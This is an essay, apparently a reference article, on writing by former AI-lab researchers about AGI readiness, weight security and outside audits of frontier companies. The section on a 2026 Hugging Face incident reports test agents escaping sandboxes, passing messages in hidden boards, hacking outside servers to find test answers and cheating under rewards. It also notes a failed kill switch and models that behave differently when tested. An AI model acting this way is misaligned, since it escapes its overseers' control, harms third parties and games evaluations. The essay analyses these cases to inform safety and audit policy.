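# Strategy and readiness essays by former frontier AI lab researchers

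## Who the authors are and what they write

Former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published many essays on where the technology is going and what people should do about it. Most of these writers worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; a few come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. They publish in personal newsletters, on web forums and on X, and occasionally in magazines. They write about how ready the world is for human-level AI, how likely a catastrophe is, who should inspect the companies, who should hold the power that such systems bring, and whether the United States and China are racing to build them. Some are badly frightened, while others think the field overrates its own products. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* get most of the public attention but are a small part of this writing.

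### Five terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Authors set the threshold differently, so two who predict different dates for AGI may disagree more about what the term means than about what will happen. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and people with "short timelines" expect that soon. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

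*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Fortune (2025) defined it more broadly, as keeping AI working toward human goals and values. A system could meet the first definition but not the second if it obeyed a developer who used it against everyone else.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months, and a slow one would take years or longer. Paul Christiano (2026) describes the usual mechanism in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Once AI systems do all of the research that improves AI, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, which produce the next improvement. He says it is very uncertain whether this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

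### The authors

| Author | Lab and role | Years there | Left | Main place of publication | Present position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI: head of policy research, then senior adviser for AGI readiness | 2018–2024 | October 2024 | His Substack newsletter | Executive director of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI: ran the language model alignment team | 2017–2021 | 2021 | Web forums, his own blogs | Member of OpenAI's nonprofit board since September 2026; adviser to the US government |
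| Richard Ngo | DeepMind, then OpenAI: alignment and governance researcher | At OpenAI 2021–2024 | 2024 | The forum LessWrong, X | Independent |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI: product safety, dangerous capability evaluations, AGI readiness | 2020–2024 | Late 2024 | *Clear-Eyed AI*, his Substack newsletter | AI safety researcher and writer |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI: governance researcher | 2022–2024 | April 2024 | LessWrong, the AI Futures Project's site | Head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit he founded after leaving |
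| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI: founding member and researcher | 2015–2017 and 2023–2024 | 2017, and again in 2024 | X, YouTube, interviews | Anthropic's pretraining team since May 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI: co-founder and chief scientist | 2015–2024 | May 2024 | Talks and interviews | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, his own lab, since July 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta: founding head of its AI research lab, then chief AI scientist | 2013–2025 | End of 2025 | Papers, talks, social media | Executive chairman of AMI Labs, the company he founded on leaving |

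According to MATS's *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, Brundage joined OpenAI from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and held three posts at OpenAI in six years. In the last, he advised the company on how to prepare for AGI. He left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 he announced AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Fortune (2026) summed up its premise as "AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework".

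Adler saw more of OpenAI's day-to-day work than most of the others. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he described arriving in December 2020, when the company had about 180 people. Within a week or so, his manager told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. More people followed over the next two or three months, and Christiano left during that time to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Adler had joined to run product safety before OpenAI had a content policy. He later led the early deployment of GPT-4, then the company's tests for dangerous capabilities (with Rosie Campbell), then research on AI agents and AGI readiness. In 2025, he and eleven other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company should stay under nonprofit control.

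Karpathy is the hardest to classify because he keeps changing jobs. He left OpenAI in 2017 to run Tesla's self-driving work, returned in 2023, left again the next year to start an education company, and joined Anthropic in May 2026. Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) that his task there is to build a team that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up research on training Claude. In July, he cut his X biography to a single line, and people thought he had resigned. 杨 reported in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (2026) that he denied it.

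LeCun and Sutskever only partly fit this group, because neither writes long strategy essays. They express their views in talks and interviews, and LeCun also in technical papers and many posts. Their views matter because both have technical authority and doubt that enlarging today's systems is enough.

### The two famous pieces

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that vastly more capable systems would soon follow, and that the US government should take charge of the project and keep it ahead of China. Ngo, who knew him at OpenAI, thinks Aschenbrenner told himself that calling for a race helped safety, partly because it brought safety ideas to more important people.

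Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

### What kinds of writing these are

The essays come in several kinds, and a reader has to check each kind differently.

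A *departure statement* explains why someone left. Adler's, posted on X in January 2025, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble", as Fortune reported, and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. Such statements were still common in late 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both of "playing with our lives", according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). In October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published his reasons in The Atlantic. His main complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), is that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, whereas nuclear engineers and aviation authorities build in redundancy beforehand. Robinson clearly had a good view of how launches went,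 but readers have only his word for most of his account, and someone who has just resigned has every reason to justify the decision.

A *policy argument* proposes a rule or an institution. Brundage, for example, argues for outside audits, and Adler proposes a minimum testing period before a company releases a frontier model. The author's past employment matters less here, because readers can judge the proposal by its reasoning and, if it is adopted, by its results.

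A *probability estimate* states how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and later chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, wrote in Time that there is roughly a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* objects that nobody can test such predictions. This is true of the number alone, since extinction happens once or not at all and would leave nobody to check the prediction. But the objection applies less to the reasons behind the number, because many of them concern things that will or won't happen within a few years.

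In an *independent test*, an author outside the company runs an experiment on its system. The clearest example is Adler's June 2025 *Clear-Eyed AI* post, "Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?" This kind is the easiest to trust because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test, though the result applies only to the narrow thing measured.

A *retrospective* looks back at what the author and his colleagues did. Ngo began a series of retrospectives in 2026 with a history of how, in his view, the AI companies captured the AI safety movement, and he has promised more on the power dynamics inside OpenAI while he was there. The main weakness of retrospectives is that they rely on memory. For example, Ngo once discussed his criticisms of *Situational Awareness* with Aschenbrenner, but admits he no longer remembers Aschenbrenner's answers well enough to report them.

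A *scenario* tells a story about the future and gives dates for its events. *AI 2027* is the main example. It dates events to the month, so readers can compare it with what happens, which they can't do with an essay that says only that great changes are near. Adler's account of an afternoon spent playing the rogue AI in a crisis simulation is somewhat similar, though he offers it as a lesson about risk, not as a forecast.

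### What leaving changes

Frontier labs review what their staff publish. Brundage gave this as one reason for leaving OpenAI. He wrote in his departure essay that so many people there now checked the company's output, from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. Joe Carlsmith (2025) showed a post to his employer even before he joined. He published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* about two weeks before his first day, and mentioned in it that Anthropic's communications staff had seen it first. He added that he spoke only for himself, and nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the post, but writers may well write differently when they know their employer will read the draft.

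Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Vox published the terms that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI then released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and believed at the time that he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Brundage, Ngo and Adler all left after the change. People who left earlier may have kept quiet about OpenAI before the summer of 2024 because they had signed, so their silence is very weak evidence that they were content.

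Fear had some of the same effect even without a contract. Ngo writes that he did many things at OpenAI out of fear of getting on the wrong side of its executives, and that colleagues kept the company's misbehaviour secret because of the non-disparagement agreements. This is one man's angry recollection, but it also reflects badly on him, and people don't usually invent such things about themselves.

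The most obvious benefit of leaving a lab is time. Adler published three pieces in three weeks of June and July 2025: an experiment on ChatGPT, the crisis-simulation essay, and a count of state AI bills in which he found that 40% barely mention AI. It's hard to imagine anyone doing that alongside a full-time job at a company that releases a new model every few months.

Researchers who leave a lab can still have a stake in what they argue for. Brundage now runs an organisation devoted to the audits he recommends, and LeCun's company depends on the success of an alternative to the language models he criticises. People often build what they already believed in, so these interests don't discredit either man, but they give readers reason to examine the arguments and not only the fact that the two men left.

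Some of these authors also wrote while working at a lab. LeCun argued against language models for years as a senior Meta employee. In 2020, four years before he left OpenAI, Brundage led a long paper on how outsiders could verify AI developers' claims, and Adler worked on ways for people to prove online that they are human while he was still employed there. Christiano wrote his 2023 essays on catastrophe and on company safety commitments at the Alignment Research Center, between his two connections with OpenAI. Although he was returning to OpenAI when he made his 2026 statement, he says in it that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Karpathy expressed his best-known doubts about AGI in an October 2025 interview, when he belonged to no frontier lab, and he now works at Anthropic.

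### Who is missing

People who leave a lab and then write about it are an unrepresentative sample of its staff. They were unhappy, or at least restless, enough to leave, and they like to argue in public. Most people who leave don't, and many join a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and left in 2024 over safety disagreements, went to Anthropic, as Observer notes. The group that left OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21 founded a rival company.

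The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that the essays do not exaggerate how worried lab staff are. Coxon said his colleagues "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still employed at Anthropic, backed him in public and put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years. In July, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Standard. Like the essayists, the signatories selected themselves, so the letter can't be used to estimate what percentage of lab staff are worried. But people who quit are clearly not the only ones alarmed about AI, though they are probably more likely to criticize a named employer bluntly. Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best" while admitting that it had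 no plan yet for controlling systems smarter than people.

Seven of the eight authors in the table, all but LeCun, worked at OpenAI. Former DeepMind and Anthropic staff have written far less of this kind, so much of the supposed inside knowledge of "the labs" is about OpenAI alone, and much of it dates from before 2025.

The OpenAI authors know each other. Brundage and Adler both worked on AGI readiness there, Ngo overlapped with Aschenbrenner, and Ngo describes Christiano as the closest thing to a leader of a school of AI safety researchers who work in or near the companies. When several of them reach the same conclusion, they may have reached it by talking to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

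## What it means to be ready for AGI

Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on AGI readiness, left the company in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either.

Brundage defined being ready for AGI as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". Human-level AI doesn't appear in the definition. He thinks the term AGI encourages people to imagine a single line that a system has or hasn't crossed, and his team at OpenAI was working on a scale of levels instead. As for "beneficially", he counts it as a failure if AI is safe but most people can't get much out of it, and he worried that the gap between free and paid models would divide people into "cognitive haves and have-nots".

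### Ready now, or ready in time

Brundage distinguishes a lab's readiness from the world's. A lab is ready if it can manage the powerful systems it builds, and the world is ready if everyone else can manage them too, which includes regulating the lab. A careful lab could easily exist in an unprepared world, where its precautions would not restrain a careless competitor.

He also separated both of these from whether the lab and the world are on track to be ready when it matters. A student who couldn't pass a June exam if they took it the September before may still be on track to pass it in June. Brundage didn't give a yes or no on this, saying it depends on how safety and security culture develops inside the companies, how regulation changes their incentives, how AI capabilities develop and how hard safety turns out to be. He thought recent appointments to OpenAI's board had helped, but he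 expected to work on the remaining gaps for the rest of his career.

He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find his verdict controversial. Readers had only his word for this at the time, but in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly, according to TechRadar's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. Pachocki published this days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, so executives can evidently hold this view and still release models.

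### The argument, premise by premise

Brundage doesn't set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Within a few years, dozens of companies will have AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Managing such systems takes safeguards and institutions that don't yet exist.
3. Companies won't build enough of these on their own.
4. Governments are slow to build institutions and rarely act until a problem feels urgent.

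The second premise alone is enough to show that nobody is ready now. The other three are reasons to doubt that the gap will close in time.

The first premise looks right about speed, but nobody has yet shown that it is right about the number of developers. In the weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). That makes three companies, and hacking a few systems is well short of catastrophe. But Brundage's "next few years" aren't over, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

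The clearest evidence for the second premise concerns theft. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. RAND, a research institute, published a report that sets out security levels for protecting weights from different kinds of attacker. At level 5, the highest, a lab could withstand most operations by the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. In June 2025 Brundage knew of no company that even claimed to be reliably secure against attackers above level 3, though labs may have improved since.

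Brundage gives two reasons for the third premise. A company bears only part of the harm from an accident, so it spends less on prevention than society would want. It also can't check how careful its competitors are, so it assumes they are cutting corners and cuts some too. He accepts that commercial pressure sometimes favours safety, and OpenAI's response to the July incident supports this. It paused some of its training, at what it called significant cost, but by then the whole industry had heard about the failure. A company may face no consequences for a breach that the public never learns of.

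The fourth premise fits the United States better than Europe. By October 2024 the European Union had already passed its AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how a White House executive order, a proposal from OpenAI for federal rules and a bipartisan draft bill all appeared within about a week in early June 2026. But twenty months after Brundage's post, the bill was still a draft. Tom's Hardware reported that later in the year the White House got six companies to sign a promise to "self-police".

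### What is missing

The departure post has little to say about what readiness would consist of. Brundage filled in much of this in newsletter essays between February and June 2025. The earliest of them, *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, lists five jobs he hoped other people would take on:

- Helping people "feel the AGI", meaning grasp in their gut how serious and urgent the situation is. He found journalists, officials and people in civil society a long way from this, and even some lab employees seemed to think they were just building cool products. He suggested demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, documentaries and better-informed science fiction.
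- Technical infrastructure, social norms and law for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. He asked what the equivalent of stop lights and railway tracks would be. One candidate is a credential that proves someone is a person without revealing who they are. He also wanted it settled who is liable when an agent causes a major accident.
- The economic effects. He was "quite confident" that AI would eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years, and worried especially about call-centre workers in developing countries. He also wanted people to discuss what life should look like if everyone could retire early.
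- A bargain over the EU AI Act. He feared that American pressure would gut the law, or that AI companies would leave Europe to avoid it. Europe might, for example, drop the parts that American companies most disliked, or accept compliance with a US-backed standard.
- AI literacy. Companies had explained their products badly, so people relied on them too much for some things and used them too little for others.

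All five jobs concern the world's readiness, and Brundage doesn't say how anyone would know when one was done. His judgement of agents has held up only in part. He thought companies were overstating the importance of agents, since smarter chatbots alone would have huge effects, but seventeen months later agents caused the best-known AI accident so far. He was right, however, that the means of controlling agents didn't exist.

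In June, Brundage argued in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* that people should stop waiting for AGI to arrive as a distinct thing. The amount of AI someone has depends on how much thinking time they pay for and how many copies of a model they run, and it grows in small steps. AI also spreads, because once one lab shows that something is possible and roughly how, others soon copy it. Society currently relies on a few companies' safeguards to stop people using AI for such things as making biological weapons, which Brundage compares to keeping delicate electronics beside a water tank that is about to burst. He wants much more effort to "AI-proof" society, so that it can cope when people get dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If he is right, even an excellent lab can only give the world more time to prepare. The spread of AI is limited, however, because computer chips spread much more slowly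 than ideas, and a thief with stolen weights couldn't serve as many users as the company that trained them.

Brundage is most concrete about security. In his March 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomers" to mean people who think AI companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that few companies can hold off an attacker willing to spend about a billion dollars, the reported cost of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. He also concedes that a security measure that halved a lab's research speed would be untenable, because no lab is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor.

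Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which an employee can carry out in his head, and concentrate on the weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including the lab's own researchers. A data centre can therefore keep the weights inside while still sending out the model's answers. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to leave. Brundage would also require several people to approve any transfer, inspect the cables, post armed guards and hire experts to try repeatedly to break in. Governments and companies would share the cost of developing these measures.

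Locking up a model's weights is a plausible plan against theft, but it does little to stop an attacker who wants to corrupt the model instead. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether anyone could refute the claim

Brundage never says what would count as ready. His definition refers to "increasingly capable" systems, so the standard rises with the technology, and someone could go on saying that nobody is ready for as long as AI keeps improving. The security essay partly answers this fair criticism, since the hired experts either extract the weights or they don't. For other aspects of readiness, the best remedy is to ask whether a lab can contain, monitor and stop the models it is running this month, which is a test it could pass or fail.

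A related objection is that readiness depends on which AGI you have in mind. Preparing for a very good office assistant is very different from preparing for a system that can hack governments. Brundage would reply that there is no threshold to argue about, because whether a system is "human-level" depends on which humans, which tasks and how much money you spend running it. That reply is compatible with the claim that nobody is ready now. But he also asks whether companies and governments will be ready "at the relevant time", and if there is no point at which AI becomes AGI, it's unclear what time that is. He could give each danger its own deadline. Labs need secure weights before a model is worth a billion-dollar theft, and they need working controls on agents before agents can break out of a test.

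Other critics would say that societies usually adapt after the fact, as they did when they put up stop lights because there were already cars. Aviation and nuclear engineering became as safe as they are this way, but Tom's Hardware notes that the lessons came from hundreds of incidents and thousands of deaths. Learning this way requires accidents that people survive and enough time between them to make changes. Those conditions probably hold for AI literacy and perhaps even job losses, so being late on them is bad but tolerable, but they don't hold for an irreversible loss of control over AI. Warnings don't guarantee preparation, and Brundage points out that many people had warned about pandemics before COVID.

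### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. Agents being tested found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

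| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' improvised message board; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service; it rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
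| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to Axios, the agents had by then run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into part of OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets.

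The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Many agents already had the answer but kept going because they had read that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so those agents gained nothing from the break-in.

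Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blames faulty reward functions and says few people understand the limits of sandboxes. She is right that the agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, but a lab that can't contain a program with a faulty reward function still isn't ready for AGI.

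OpenAI was not ready to develop these models safely. It had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but hadn't run them on this test. It later estimated that the current version, which it had improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was much better prepared to deploy models to customers. It reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Deployment hasn't gone perfectly either. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that OpenAI has also admitted its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

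The world did better than Brundage's verdict suggests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. But Hugging Face is an AI company that used AI models to defend itself, and a hospital or a town council would probably have done much worse. Outside scrutiny was late and narrow. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. OpenAI had two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings staff missed in May and June. Brundage had argued a year earlier that outsiders should look at a company's overall practices and not only at individual models.

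One incident can't settle whether OpenAI is on track. OpenAI's response was substantial. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing, and for the most severe alerts staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the failure in the spring was mostly in safety culture, one of the things Brundage said the outcome would depend on. One team saw the agents misbehaving in May, but the people who led the response in July didn't know what it had found. New monitoring software alone can't fix that. OpenAI said in August that it eventually wanted shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. Robinson, the safety employee who resigned that autumn, has since cited another incident, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

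## Outside audits of AI companies

Brundage's main remedy for the gaps he described is outside auditing, in which independent experts examine what the public can't see inside a company and report whether its safety claims are true. He worked towards this in essays during 2025 and co-founded AVERI that year to promote it.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), Brundage names three things that society needs to govern the most capable AI. *Standards* spell out what counts as safe and secure enough, much as food law limits contaminants. *Incentives* give companies a reason to meet the standards. He would most like the US government to fine companies that don't, but he also wants pressure from insurers, investors and government buyers, since insurance premiums may influence a company that isn't worried about lawsuits. *Evidence* lets others,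 including distrustful rivals, confirm that a company complies. It can come from what the company publishes, from outside assessors, or from employees protected by a whistleblower policy.

Removing any one of these makes the other two much less effective. Without standards, auditors can only hold a company to its own promises, and a company that promises little will pass. Without incentives, a company can ignore good standards. Customers might supply the incentive by insisting on an audit, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some labs, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, hardly sell anything.

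The EU's AI Act has fines and a duty to report serious incidents, but regulators can't punish a company for an incident they don't know about. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

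### Why audit the whole company

A month before the triad, Brundage argued in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that people who work on AI safety and policy pay too much attention to individual systems. He suggested asking less often whether a particular OpenAI model is safe and more often whether OpenAI is going to cause a catastrophe.

Some risks can't be tied to a single model. Whether a thief can steal a model depends partly on how quickly the company patches its software and whether staff can open work accounts on their own phones. A burst of questions about flaws in an open-source library could come from the people who maintain it or from a government agency that wants to attack its users. It takes a team of investigators to tell which. A company might also keep its most capable model to itself and use it to build the next one, so a check required only before a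 product launch would never take place. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Brundage's other reasons for auditing companies rather than individual systems are more practical. Companies change their policies less often than their products. By his count, Anthropic had publicly revised its responsible scaling policy at most four times by May 2025, while each leading lab had launched more than four systems over the same period. Because outside experts are scarce, he argues, they should study what will still be in place when they finish. It's also hard to define a single "system." If OpenAI gave its Deep Research product far more computing power, whether to count the result as the same system would be an arbitrary choice.

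The hardest cases involve deliberate deception, which Brundage calls "the Volkswagen problem" after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. He says that only an organisation-level inspection can solve it, because inspectors need to establish whether they are looking at the real system. This is slightly too strong, since researchers exposed Volkswagen without inspecting the company, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. But outsiders can't run a similar test on a model that an AI company uses only internally.

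Two months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly concluded in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislation should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A drawback of this approach is that it leaves out small developers. A small developer's model trained on specialised data, for instance, could be dangerous in one field while scoring badly on general tests. And if dangerous systems spread to dozens of companies, as Brundage expects, many of them may be too small for such a law to cover.

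### The institute and its plan

AVERI is a think tank that wants to make audits of frontier labs "effective and universal". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become the industry's auditor. Its money comes from foundations, individuals (including current and former lab employees) and the AI Underwriting Company, and no donor provides a majority. The AI Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in AVERI's success because it has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

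AVERI launched in January 2026 together with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has more than 40 authors, Adler among them. A note on the first page warns that not every author endorses every claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing the AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks;
- the AI behaving in ways nobody intended;
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data;
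- harms that arise from people's relationship with the AI, such as emotional dependence.

To assess these risks, auditors would examine the company's models and their safeguards, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would check the hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean that the company is training a model it hasn't disclosed.

Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost estimates are rough guesses.

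| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, from the outside; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems in systems they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
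| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, with authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

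The authors recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 in the near future for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They include AAL-4 because countries that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China, might one day need to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

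### What an AAL-2 audit would tell an outsider

Suppose auditors spend six months at a lab and publish an AAL-2 report. They reran a sample of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, got the same results, and found that staff had followed the company's release procedure for its newest model.

An insurer could reasonably conclude from this that the company hadn't picked out its most flattering results, at least in the areas the auditors examined, and that its release procedure works in practice. The insurer would also know that customers are using the model the auditors tested, because auditors at this level compare the statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models. The insurer could conclude much less from an AAL-1 report, because the auditors would largely have taken the company's word about the procedure and could say little more than that they had found nothing alarming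 in a few weeks of testing.

The insurer still couldn't conclude that the model is safe, because the company might have followed a lax release procedure. The insurer also couldn't rely on the report to judge systems that the auditors didn't sample. If auditors had visited OpenAI in June 2026 and sampled the logs of its hacking tests, they might have found the agents' message board, but they would have missed it if they had looked only at ChatGPT. The conclusions would also go out of date quickly, since a company can change what a model can do by connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when any of them no longer holds.

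### Objections

Companies that pay their own auditors may get the answers they want. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI labs would have even fewer potential clients. Rules in finance often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could keep each client below that share.

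Their proposed safeguards include public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. They concede that these aren't enough, because an auditor who wants more work, or continued access to future models, still has a reason to be lenient. Insurers, a fund run by regulators or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead of the companies being audited. But they don't choose between these options, and ask only for progress by the end of 2026. Leaving this unresolved is the plan's biggest weakness, though I would not call it a failure of the general idea.

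Labs may also refuse to show outsiders their secrets. Brundage argues in his security essay that almost nobody needs direct access to a model's weights, yet AAL-3 auditors would have full access to every model. The two positions are compatible if auditors can test a model without being able to copy it. They could work on the company's premises and computers, or divide the most sensitive material among themselves, as companies do when they inspect each other's books before a merger. Software for this is immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one system, made by OpenMined, but only with small models that aren't in commercial use. Because of secrecy, the company's board would get the full report and the public only a summary.

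Skilled auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people assess frontier AI full-time at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. The authors suggest that large accounting or security firms could hire such groups as subcontractors, and that academics could train as auditors. These measures might supply enough auditors for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but they accept that nobody could meet the demand if every lab wanted the highest levels at once. A law that requires more audits than competent people can perform will probably produce bad audits.

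Bad audits could be worse than none if people rely on them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that companies that make and sell AI also help design its evaluations and use the results as marketing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and require them to state the assurance level and everything they left out. That helps careful readers, but others may mistake an assurance level such as "AAL-2" for a safety grade. The level describes only how confident the auditors are, and they could be very confident that a company is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to fix problems before a report comes out. This is good for safety, but it means that most published reports will look favourable.

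### Private auditors and public rules

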